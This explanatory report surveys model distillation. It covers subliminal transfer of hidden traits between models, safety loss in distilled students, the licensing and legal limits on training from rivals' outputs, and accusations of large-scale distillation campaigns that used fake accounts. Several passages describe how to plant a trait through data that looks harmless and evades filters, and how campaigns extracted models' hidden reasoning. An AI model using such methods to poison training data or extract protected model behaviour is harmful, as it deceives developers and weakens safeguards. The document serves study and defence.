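Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of this. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters θ₀, and the teacher takes one small training step that lowers its loss *L* on some trait. Its parameters move by εΔ, where Δ = −∇*L*(θ₀). The student then takes one step towards matching the teacher's outputs on an unrelated input. Let *J* be the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the parameters. The two models' outputs differ by about ε*J*Δ, so a student that minimises the squared difference, with step size η, moves by

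$$\delta \approx \eta\varepsilon\, J^{\top}J\Delta$$

and its own loss on the trait changes by approximately

$$\nabla L \cdot \delta = -\eta\varepsilon\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \le 0$$

Because a squared length can't be negative, matching the teacher on any input will, to a first approximation, either lower the student's loss on the trait or leave it unchanged. If the two models start from different parameters, their derivatives also differ, and matching the teacher can raise or lower that loss.

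The theorem covers only one step of training, but real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests longer training on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits with the first ten. The student started from the same parameters and trained only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It then classified real digits with 55% accuracy, against 10% for guessing.

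At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that would improve imitation with the direction that would improve digit recognition. The two were slightly aligned on 78% of steps. When they removed the part of each update that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, while imitation continued as before. So the slight alignment caused the student to learn digits, at least in this network. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the mathematics beyond a single step and confirms experimentally that transfer in this setting requires the shared start.

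The theorem doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, however. There the teacher differed from the student only in its instructions, and its parameters hadn't moved. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for that case. Inside a model, each token has a long list of numbers called activations. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts these activations, on average, in one particular direction:

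$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(\text{trait instruction}, x) - h(\text{neutral instruction}, x)\right]$$

Here *h* stands for the activations and *x* for a prompt about numbers. The shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student trained on those numbers can reproduce them by learning a similar shift, which also makes it favour cats when someone asks about animals.

Blank and colleagues tested this by removing the shift from the teacher while it wrote the lists, which eliminated nearly all of the effect. Adding the shift without any instruction restored the effect. They also found that some animals, including giraffes and frogs, don't transfer in Qwen. Adding the shift for those animals directly to the model doesn't make it favour them either. Different models represent the same idea with different directions, which would explain why traits rarely transfer between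 models. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which a trait passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

### Where the effect disappears

Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the animal result and then tried other traits, tasks and models. The effect was strong in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. The Qwen student named one politician, Donald Trump, in 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. Chess moves also carried traits, though generally less well than numbers. But when the teacher's favourite animal was the elephant, dog or tiger, Qwen became less likely to name it. The team couldn't repeat the GPT-4.1 experiments because OpenAI no longer offers that kind of training.

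How strongly a student inherits a trait depends heavily on the training method. Most of these experiments on open-weight models used LoRA, which saves compute by freezing a model's weights and training small matrices added to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex the added matrices can be. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Transfer weakened at much lower or higher ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

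Trait inheritance also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Qwen's default prompt identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. With this prompt in both training and testing, a student of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves in 50.4% of answers at the best rank. The figure was 19.9% when the test prompt identified the model as ChatGPT, and 12.9% when the test had no system prompt.

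The paper's title is an overstatement, since Kitkana and Arora got the effect in a small network without LoRA. But for language models, Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training, so on present evidence a developer who trains all of a model's weights seems to be at less risk. It's unclear what this implies for the original GPT-4.1 results, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

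### Does safety training carry over?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether students learn to refuse harmful requests when trained on a careful teacher's refusals. They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three students on its replies. They then measured how often each model gave an unsafe answer on MultiJail, a different set of harmful prompts.

Other students had no such lessons. Guha and colleagues tested their OpenThinker models, which had trained on reasoning about maths, code and science, on the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three small models on the harmless questions in Dolly. For DeepSeek-R1, *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) gives the teacher's results on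 a set of risky questions in Chinese, and *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) gives the average for six students. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, with a dash where the study doesn't give the teacher's rate:

| Student | Training data | Test | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | o1-mini's replies to harmful prompts | MultiJail | 3.1 | 5.0 | 21.6 |
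| Qwen3-8B | The same | MultiJail | 3.1 | 5.7 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | The same | MultiJail | 3.1 | 12.5 | 13.9 |
| Six DeepSeek-R1 students | R1's outputs | Chinese risky questions | 0.0 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | Reasoning traces | HarmBench | – | 14.5 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Harmless questions | HarmBench | – | 12.2 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmless questions | HarmBench | – | 17.7 | 30.8 |
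| Gemma 2 2B | Harmless questions | SORRY-Bench | – | 16.0 | 51.4 |

Wherever the teacher's rate is known, the students ended up less safe than the teacher. Most also became less safe than they were before training, although Llama 3 8B's change is too small to be meaningful. DeepSeek's students are the exception, giving fewer harmful answers than the models they came from. Their refusal rate barely changed, from 60.7% to 59.4%, compared with 67.6% for R1. However, *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found a distilled R1 model less safe than the model it came from in every test.

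Much of the loss probably comes from further training of any kind. When Budathoki and colleagues trained the same models on Dolly's human-written answers instead of a teacher's, Gemma's rate of harmful answers on SORRY-Bench rose to 53.2% and Qwen's on HarmBench to 31.9%, about the same as with distillation. Only Llama did much worse with the teacher, at 39.8% compared with 22.5%. Formatting mattered more than whether the answers came from a teacher. The figures in the table come from training with the markers that separate turns in a chat. Without those markers, Gemma's rate was 19.2% and Qwen's was 17.8%, though the students also improved less at following instructions.

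The teacher's answers can also weaken a student's refusals. Zhang and colleagues had a model sort o1-mini's replies, and it classed a third as borderline, such as careful discussions of a sensitive subject. Earlier research had found that training on such material has this effect. A stronger teacher doesn't necessarily produce a safer student. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that students' safety varied with the teacher, but not in proportion to its size or ability.

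Losing refusals is more serious when the student still writes good answers. In Schaffelder and Gatt's tests, training on human answers made Llama more harmful and less coherent, while training on model-written answers weakened its safeguards but preserved the quality of its writing. Training on harmless-looking outputs from a stronger model can also increase a student's harmful abilities.

### What filtering can and cannot remove

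A filter can remove anything it can recognise in a single example. A text search can find the teacher's name, and software can check the answer to a maths problem. When Zhang and colleagues removed the borderline replies, two of their three students gave fewer unsafe answers, though all three remained worse at maths than before distillation. Checking the reasoning as well as the answer helps. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the reasoning in R1's apparently safe responses sometimes contained dangerous details, such as the components of a poison, or hesitation over a harmful request.

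Filtering can make a dataset less repetitive by deleting near-duplicates, but it can't add rare words or unusual approaches that the teacher never writes. Those have to come from other models or from people.

Subliminal traits are harder still to filter out, because each number list is harmless and the signal is spread across thousands of them. Nief and colleagues describe earlier work that eliminated the effect by ignoring the tokens on which teacher and student make different predictions. This method requires access to the teacher, which someone who downloads a finished dataset may not have. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found traces of the teacher's shift in the updates the data would cause in a student. They suggest looking for these traces to audit data that would pass ordinary checks.

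Carefully selecting what a model trains on can even create a trait without a teacher. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on uniformly random numbers and changed the models' favourite animal by choosing which numbers to leave out of the loss. The work is preliminary. An ordinary filter is unlikely to produce such a selection by accident, but someone who publishes a dataset could do it on purpose.

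A developer who can't rule this out can start the student from a different base model than the teacher's, which removes most of the known risk. The developer can also test the finished student for traits unrelated to its training. This test works best with the system prompt used in training, because the wolf preference that Nief and colleagues found mostly disappeared under any other prompt.

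## Which licences and laws govern training on another model's outputs?

A single training example can be subject to the licence of its source dataset, the terms of service of the company whose model helped write it, copyright law, and the laws on trade secrets and computer access. The terms of service are the most direct obstacle, since the big providers forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. But the terms bind only those customers, and it's uncertain whether US courts would enforce the ban. No court seems to have decided such a case yet.

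### One record under four sets of rules

In one of Dynosaur's faulty records, for example, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the instruction, "Please generate a review based on the app name". The input, com.mantz_it.rfanalyzer, comes from the app_reviews dataset, and the output is a review by someone who used the app.

| Rules | What they cover in this record | Whom they can bind |
|---|---|---|
| Licence of app_reviews | The app name and the review | Anyone who copies the row, so far as the licensor has rights in it |
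| OpenAI's terms | The instruction | The Dynosaur team, as OpenAI's customers |
| Copyright | Probably the review, probably not the instruction | Everyone |
| Trade-secret law | Probably nothing, since OpenAI gave the sentence to a customer | Anyone who gets a secret by improper means |
| Computer-access law | How the team reached the model | Anyone who gets in without permission |

OpenAI's model wrote the whole example in an Alpaca record, so no dataset licence applies to it, and OpenAI's terms cover both the instruction and the answer.

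### The licence of the source dataset

Yin and colleagues left out every dataset that had no licence, a licence tagged "unknown" or "other", or a Creative Commons licence forbidding adaptations. A missing licence isn't permission, because by default the owner of a copyrighted work keeps all the rights in it.

Dynosaur's list of excluded licences does not include those that forbid only commercial use. Each example stays under the licence of its source, so the examples have no common licence. A company that wants to sell a model trained on them would have to trace each task to its source and drop those whose licences forbid commercial use.

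This kind of filter depends on the licence uploaders entered on the dataset page, and they often enter none or the wrong one. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets by tracing each one back to its creators. On popular hosting sites, over 70% had no licence listed, and over half of the listed licences were wrong. Many of the errors on Hugging Face made a dataset look freer to use than its creators intended. Dynosaur's rule protects against missing licences by discarding those datasets, including many whose creators would have been happy to share them, but it doesn't detect wrong licences.

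Even a correct licence covers only what the licensor owns. According to the summary in Dynosaur's prompt, the creators of app_reviews text-mined the reviews from elsewhere. They can't pass on rights to the reviews unless the reviewers gave them those rights. The Data Provenance Initiative later audited nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. It found that under a third had restrictive licences themselves, but over 80% of the content in widely used datasets came from sources with non-commercial restrictions.

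Licence restrictions also get lost after the dataset stage. A 2025 study of licences on Hugging Face and GitHub found that in 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, developers dropped restrictive clauses by relicensing the work on permissive terms.

### What the providers' terms forbid

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, collected the clauses that several companies attach to their models. These are four of them:

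| Service | Date of the terms | What a customer may not do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | Use output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI" |
| Anthropic, for consumers | May 2024 | Develop anything that competes "with our Services", including by training AI models |
| Google's Gemini API | February 2025 | "develop models that compete with the Services", or extract or replicate the underlying models |
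| Microsoft Copilot | July 2024 | "create, train or improve (directly or indirectly) any other AI service" |

Companies revise these terms often, so the current wording may differ.

OpenAI's clause probably permits training a small model that only predicts star ratings, because such a model hardly competes with ChatGPT. Microsoft's restriction would apply to the same model if it runs as an AI service. A general assistant competes with ChatGPT much more clearly. OpenAI's clause also refers to output of any kind, so it makes no exception for a method like Dynosaur, in which the model wrote only the instructions.

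Viswanathan and colleagues warn users of Prompt2Model, whose teacher is GPT-3.5-turbo, that OpenAI's ban creates "potential legal concerns" for commercial applications. They were exploring open-weight teachers as a way around the ban.

Some open-weight licences allow developers to train other models on a model's outputs. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and expressly allows people to distil it. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no ban on training competitors, so a developer may train a competing model on their outputs but not on ChatGPT's. Meta's Llama 2 licence barred the use of outputs to improve any other large language model. Llama 3.1's licence lifted that ban in July 2024, on condition that the names of derived models begin with "Llama".

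A model that anyone can download may still come with terms that restrict distillation. Stability AI's licence for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium forbids using the model's output to create other foundation models, and Cohere's policy for Aya Expanse forbids generating synthetic data for commercial purposes.

### Who owns a model's output?

A provider probably doesn't hold the copyright in its model's answers. If it did, it could sue anyone who copied them, including people who aren't its customers. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that copyright protects AI output only to the extent that a person determined its expressive elements, and that writing a prompt is generally not enough. Two months later, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that a copyrighted work must have a human author.

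The claim to human authorship of outputs is especially weak in distillation, because software usually sends the prompts, thousands at a time, and nobody shapes the individual answers. If a court did find a human author, that author would more likely be the customer who wrote the prompt than the provider. Several providers' terms also disclaim ownership of output or assign the rights to the user, as Henderson and Lemley point out, while forbidding the user to use that output to compete with the provider.

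Henderson and Lemley also doubt that copyright covers model weights, since a training process produces them automatically and they are arguably just a functional part of a machine. This weakens open-weight licences. Meta can enforce its naming rule by threatening to withdraw a copyright licence, but that threat has no force if the weights aren't protected by copyright. Someone who downloads an unofficial copy of the model may never have agreed to a contract either.

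The Ross Intelligence case suggests how much difference copyright would make. Ross built a legal search tool to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw and trained it on material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, its editors' short summaries of legal points. In February 2025 a federal court in Delaware rejected Ross's defence of fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Ross lost again in the Third Circuit federal appeals court. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges were careful to say it was not a generative AI case, but that copyright lawyers expected others to test the reasoning in pending AI suits almost immediately.

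Ross trained a competing product on a rival's text, as distillers do, but the headnotes it used were written by people. An AI company can't use this precedent to protect text its model wrote unless it first establishes that the text is copyrighted and that the company owns the copyright.

### Why the terms are hard to enforce

If a provider has no copyright in its model's outputs, its main claim is breach of contract. Proving that a contract exists is usually easy. US courts generally uphold terms that a user has clicked to accept, reject terms that are only posted somewhere on the site, and disagree about sign-in pages that only mention the terms. Most large AI companies do enough to meet the courts' standard. A contract is harder to prove when people can use a service without an account, as they could with one version of ChatGPT in October 2024. In *Meta v. Bright Data*, a California court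 ruled that Meta's terms did not stop a company from collecting public Facebook and Instagram posts without logging in.

A bigger weakness is that contracts don't bind outsiders. Suppose a company that never agreed to OpenAI's terms trains a model on ChatGPT conversations that many users have posted online. Gudibande and colleagues collected much of their data for testing imitation from posts like these. OpenAI might have a claim against the users, but its terms generally allow them to share output, and few of them could pay much in damages.

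The same goes for Dynosaur's record. The team that queried GPT-3.5-turbo had a contract with OpenAI, but someone who only downloads the finished dataset does not. The licence of app_reviews still applies to that person, because copyright binds everyone.

Then there is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contract law in the United States is state law. The federal Copyright Act bars state claims that amount to a copyright by another name, and courts disagree about when a contract does that. Three cases matter most here:

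- **ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996).** The Seventh Circuit enforced a licence on an uncopyrightable database. It reasoned that a contract affects only the two parties who made it, whereas copyright works against everyone. Many courts follow this ruling, and in those courts a ban on distillation has a good chance.
- **ML Genius v. Google (2022).** Genius, a site where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics. The Second Circuit threw out the claim because Genius was trying to control copying, which is the business of copyright law. Henderson and Lemley consider this almost the same situation as distillation.
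- **X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024).** X, formerly Twitter, sued a company that collected and sold its users' public posts. Judge William Alsup ruled that X was using its terms to set up a private copyright system over material it didn't own, which would also deprive others of fair use.

The comparison with Genius is imperfect, though, because copyright covers song lyrics, even if Genius didn't hold the rights, but may not cover text without an author. A provider could therefore argue that its outputs are outside copyright law altogether, so the Act doesn't override contracts over them. Henderson and Lemley reply that Congress left some material unprotected for the public's benefit, and that private contracts shouldn't be able to undo that. Most of the cases they cite support this view, but one from the Eleventh Circuit, about ideas, contradicts it, and they hope other courts will ignore it.

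A ban on competing may also conflict with competition law. An AI company is usually free to refuse a customer, but courts are more suspicious when it serves only customers who agree not to compete with it. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), an appeals court refused to enforce a software copyright because the licence barred the customer from developing rival software for 99 years. The doctrine the court relied on applies only to copyright claims, so it would be of limited use against a contract claim over text that nobody owns.

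Finally, the harm is hard to measure in money. The customer paid for every answer, so the provider would have to prove how much business it lost because a rival model was trained on those answers.

In early 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no AI company that had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms; the companies had only suspended accounts. But a term of doubtful enforceability can still have a large effect on people who would rather not test it. Taori and colleagues limited Alpaca to academic use partly because of OpenAI's terms. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) consider going further than asking users for clearer consent, by voiding problematic terms and penalising companies for the cumulative use of unenforceable ones.

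### What a provider could still argue

Henderson and Lemley make a strong case against enforcing the terms on the general public. Their case is weaker when the user is an AI company that opens its own accounts and sends millions of prompts, because that company has agreed to the terms. A court that follows ProCD may find that agreement enough to enforce them.

Judge Alsup's reasoning also leaves room for such a claim. He said he was concerned with standard terms that a platform imposed on hundreds of millions of users, not with a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties. A dispute between two AI companies with legal departments is closer to the latter, although neither company will have negotiated the standard terms. The X case also involved posts that were already public, whereas a model's answer doesn't exist until the provider's computers produce it. The provider can argue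 that it is selling a service on conditions, not restricting access to information that was free to all.

Trade-secret law is less promising at first sight. It protects valuable information that a business takes reasonable steps to keep secret, but it expressly allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by examining it. The law firm Beck Reed Riden points out in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that a distiller needs only ordinary access to the model, and doesn't have to steal weights or break into a server. It's also hard for a developer to claim that an answer is secret after giving it to a paying customer.

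The best precedent for a model provider is probably *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a company sold life insurance quotes from a database. Anyone could get a quote free online, but a rival used software to collect tens of millions of them. The Eleventh Circuit held in 2020 that taking so many could amount to stealing the secret database, even though each quote was public, and in 2024 it upheld a judgment against the rival. A provider could argue that millions of answers similarly reveal what makes its model valuable.

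The analogy isn't perfect, because the insurance quotes were parts of a stored database and the copy reproduced them exactly, whereas a student model only approximates its teacher's behaviour. The argument would be stronger for hidden reasoning traces, which companies do try to keep secret. OpenAI has threatened to ban users who try to trick its models into revealing them.

How the distiller got access also matters, because the federal trade-secret statute counts misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic calls distillation a generally legitimate training method but accuses Chinese companies of breaking its terms by using large networks of fake accounts. Lying about one's identity to get an account is easier to condemn than training on the model's outputs, and it could also support a fraud claim.

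The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, may also apply to fake accounts. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to use a computer system don't violate the Act just by using what they find there for a forbidden purpose. An ordinary customer therefore doesn't violate it just by training a competing model. But a company that returns under a false name after the provider has banned it may never have had permission to use the new account. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit found a company liable under the Act because it kept accessing Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. *License to Distill*, by the investment firm Variant, similarly uses "unauthorized" only for users whom a provider has explicitly banned or whose access it has revoked.

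Other claims look weaker. Trespass generally requires damage to the provider's computers, and most customers do none, even if they send a great many prompts. A court let X pursue a revised trespass claim in November 2024, but X had alleged that data collection caused server failures. The Copyright Office has also said that getting past a model's safeguards doesn't count as breaking a digital lock under copyright law.

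None of this has been properly tested in court. Variant's article, published after Anthropic's accusations, still treats a suit by the company as hypothetical. AI companies and their rivals have fought trade-secret suits, but over departing employees. According to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, a judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI on 15 June 2026 without letting xAI amend it, and Apple filed one against OpenAI on 10 July. Neither suit will settle whether a company may train on a rival's answers. A US provider that won a suit against a distiller in China would still have to collect any damages.

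### Europe and China

European law treats the output itself much as US law does, since copyright requires an author's own intellectual creation, but it differs on contracts. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), Ryanair had forbidden websites to collect its flight data for commercial purposes. The EU's Court of Justice held that if neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protects a collection of data, EU database law doesn't stop its owner from restricting its use by contract. The lack of protection thus left Ryanair freer to impose terms, the reverse of the preemption argument. A ban on distillation would still have to comply with national contract law and competition law.

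The EU's database right, which has no US equivalent, protects a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting data, whether or not the result is creative. It could matter for source datasets like those behind Dynosaur, but it's unlikely to help an AI company protect its outputs, because the Court of Justice has held that investment in creating the data doesn't count. EU trade-secret law allows reverse engineering, but only by people with no valid duty to refrain from it, so a contract can remove that freedom.

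EU law lets developers copy source texts they can lawfully access in order to mine them for patterns. Copyright owners can opt out of commercial mining by reserving their rights, which they must do in a machine-readable form if the works are online.

Chinese courts have been more willing to find copyright in AI output. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected a picture made with Stable Diffusion because the user had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings. But the court gave the rights to the user, so the ruling wouldn't help a provider much.

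China's law on unfair competition may be more useful to a model developer. An amendment in force since October 2025 forbids businesses to use fraud, coercion or ways around technical controls to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the other business and disrupts competition. That describes a network of fake accounts quite well, and the data doesn't have to be copyrighted or secret. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court has also treated the structure and parameters of an AI model as something competition law can protect. The dispute was between Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and the maker of a rival app, over a filter that turns people into cartoon characters. It concerned a copied model, not copied outputs. A US company that doesn't offer its service in China might also have trouble showing that it lost anything there.

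### Can providers object to what they did themselves?

The companies that forbid others to train on their outputs trained their own models on other people's writing, mostly without asking. Henderson and Lemley call this an "uncomfortable asymmetry". CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* also notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing American AI companies.

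AI companies continue to face copyright suits. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. In December 2025, the journalist John Carreyrou and other writers accused six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, of training on pirated copies (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers*, 2025). Sony's and Warner's music publishing businesses sued Anthropic in August 2026, alleging thousands of infringements (Chen, *Sony and Warner sue Anthropic for 'blatant violation' of copyright law*, 2026).

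The providers' main defence is that training on published works is fair use. They won an important ruling in June 2025, when a judge found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). The issue is still open. In music publishers' separate case over song lyrics, the judge called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

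William Alsup, the judge in the books case, had ruled against X a year earlier. Together, his two decisions are awkward for providers. If training on copyrighted books is fair use, it's hard to see how training on text that nobody owns could be a worse copyright violation. And if a platform can't use its terms to take away other people's fair use, an AI company may not be able to either.

A provider can answer that a distilled model is meant to replace its teacher, whereas a model trained on novels doesn't replace the novels. The distinction is reasonable, and fair-use law does give weight to market harm. But authors and publishers say that AI output competes with their work too, and Ross lost after training a direct competitor, so providers would be relying on a principle that their opponents are trying to use against them.

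Anthropic's complaint about fake accounts is stronger because it doesn't depend on who owns the text. But it doesn't answer the fairness objection in the case of a customer who pays full price, uses a real name and breaks only the rule against competing. Henderson and Lemley suspect that providers have stayed out of court partly because a company that defends its own collection of web data has little to gain from a ruling that strengthens everyone's terms of service.

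## How far have developers relied on rivals' models, and how have governments responded?

Several Chinese companies very probably used the outputs of American models on a large scale to train their own, a practice called distillation. US providers allege tens of millions of exchanges with their models, and Chinese researchers have described smaller distillation projects in their papers. It is much less clear how much distillation improved the companies' leading models. The US government has accused six companies by name and threatened sanctions, but its most concrete measure so far restricts computing power rather than distillation.

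### The February disclosures

Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI began raising concerns about DeepSeek in private soon after R1 came out. In a memo sent to the House of Representatives' select committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work and of using new, disguised methods to get past OpenAI's defences.

The same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which describes frequent attempts by companies and researchers "all over the world" to copy Gemini's abilities. The report names none of them and doesn't single out China. In the one campaign it describes in detail, someone sent over 100,000 prompts to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce its reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the campaign in real time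 and protected the reasoning traces.

In the most detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Most of the prompts concerned reasoning, coding and tool use. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which can supply the reward for reinforcement learning, and answer politically sensitive questions in ways that Chinese censorship would allow. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

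Anthropic says it matched technical records from the accounts to the three companies, and to particular researchers at DeepSeek. It also says other firms confirmed some of the findings. It published these conclusions without the records. The totals also depend on which requests Anthropic classed as distillation. This matters most for DeepSeek, because 300 engineers who each sent Claude 50 ordinary requests a day would reach its total of 150,000 in ten days. But the prompts Anthropic describes don't look like ordinary programming. Some asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which is useful mainly as training data. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are also far too many to have come from its staff's everyday work.

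Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported limits on chip exports to China, which it argued for in the same post. OpenAI and Google also have a commercial interest in the matter. These interests don't make their reports false, but outsiders can't check the counts.

### From the April memorandum to six named companies

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to extract the abilities of American models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*). He also acknowledged in it that the copies can't do everything the originals can (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). The State Department then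 sent its diplomats a cable asking them to raise the subject with foreign governments. According to TechRadar, the cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

Anthropic made its largest accusation in June, against Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. It alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from SCSP, a Washington think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. SCSP adds these exchanges to the February total to get 44.8 million, and describes all the figures as allegations by Anthropic that nobody has independently verified.

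Moonshot has faced three rounds of accusations. Anthropic made the first in February. The US government made the second in late July, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on the 16th and before China replied on the 27th. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that the administration accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable model. That week, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT systems. In September, Anthropic linked more than 23 million Claude exchanges to Moonshot, and OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*.

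On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai and listing the American models that each one targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies say the campaigns have run since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (quoted by the Associated Press, 2026). They also call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy (quoted by CyberScoop).

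The advisory adds the intelligence agencies' authority to the providers' claims. It may not add much independent evidence, because only the providers and the cloud companies that host their models can see the traffic. The agencies also infer distillation's importance partly from the number of requests. That number is evidence of how hard the companies making them tried to get the data, but it doesn't measure how much the data improved their models.

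### China's answers

China has denied the accusations from the start. Its embassy in Washington called the April claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The Commerce Ministry gave the fullest reply after the accusation over Kimi K3. China Daily covered the reply in *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (27 July 2026), and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

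The ministry says the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and have no legal basis. It argues that distillation can't explain Chinese models, because they come out so soon after American ones and sometimes lead the world, and it credits years of basic research instead. It also accuses Washington of a double standard, saying many American companies have distilled Chinese models for their own research and training. It points to opposition within the United States, where nearly 200 startups had urged the government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

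The argument about release dates is weak. A developer can collect answers from a new model as soon as it appears, and training on them can be quick. Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1 in 26 minutes. A short interval between releases does limit how much of the newest American model's output can have gone into a Chinese model's pretraining, which takes much longer. But it doesn't rule out distillation from earlier models, or late in training.

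Chinese officials seem to have been less absolute in private. American officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, according to a Reuters article that AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A US official said the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment. Although this account comes from the American side, it fits the public statement, which also describes distillation as common in both countries. China objected to the September advisory the day after it appeared.

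An analysis from Fudan University attributes the dispute to American unease about China's progress, especially its open models. Axios reports that American officials were worried about Kimi's low price and its popularity with US companies. That could explain why they made the accusation when they did, but it isn't evidence for or against the accusation.

### What developers have published themselves

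The best evidence that doesn't depend on American companies or officials comes from more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents that Reuters reviewed for its November article. These documents describe distillation from US models as a mainstream industrial practice, with software to automate it and specialists to prepare the data.

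In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to train a small model that coordinates programming agents.

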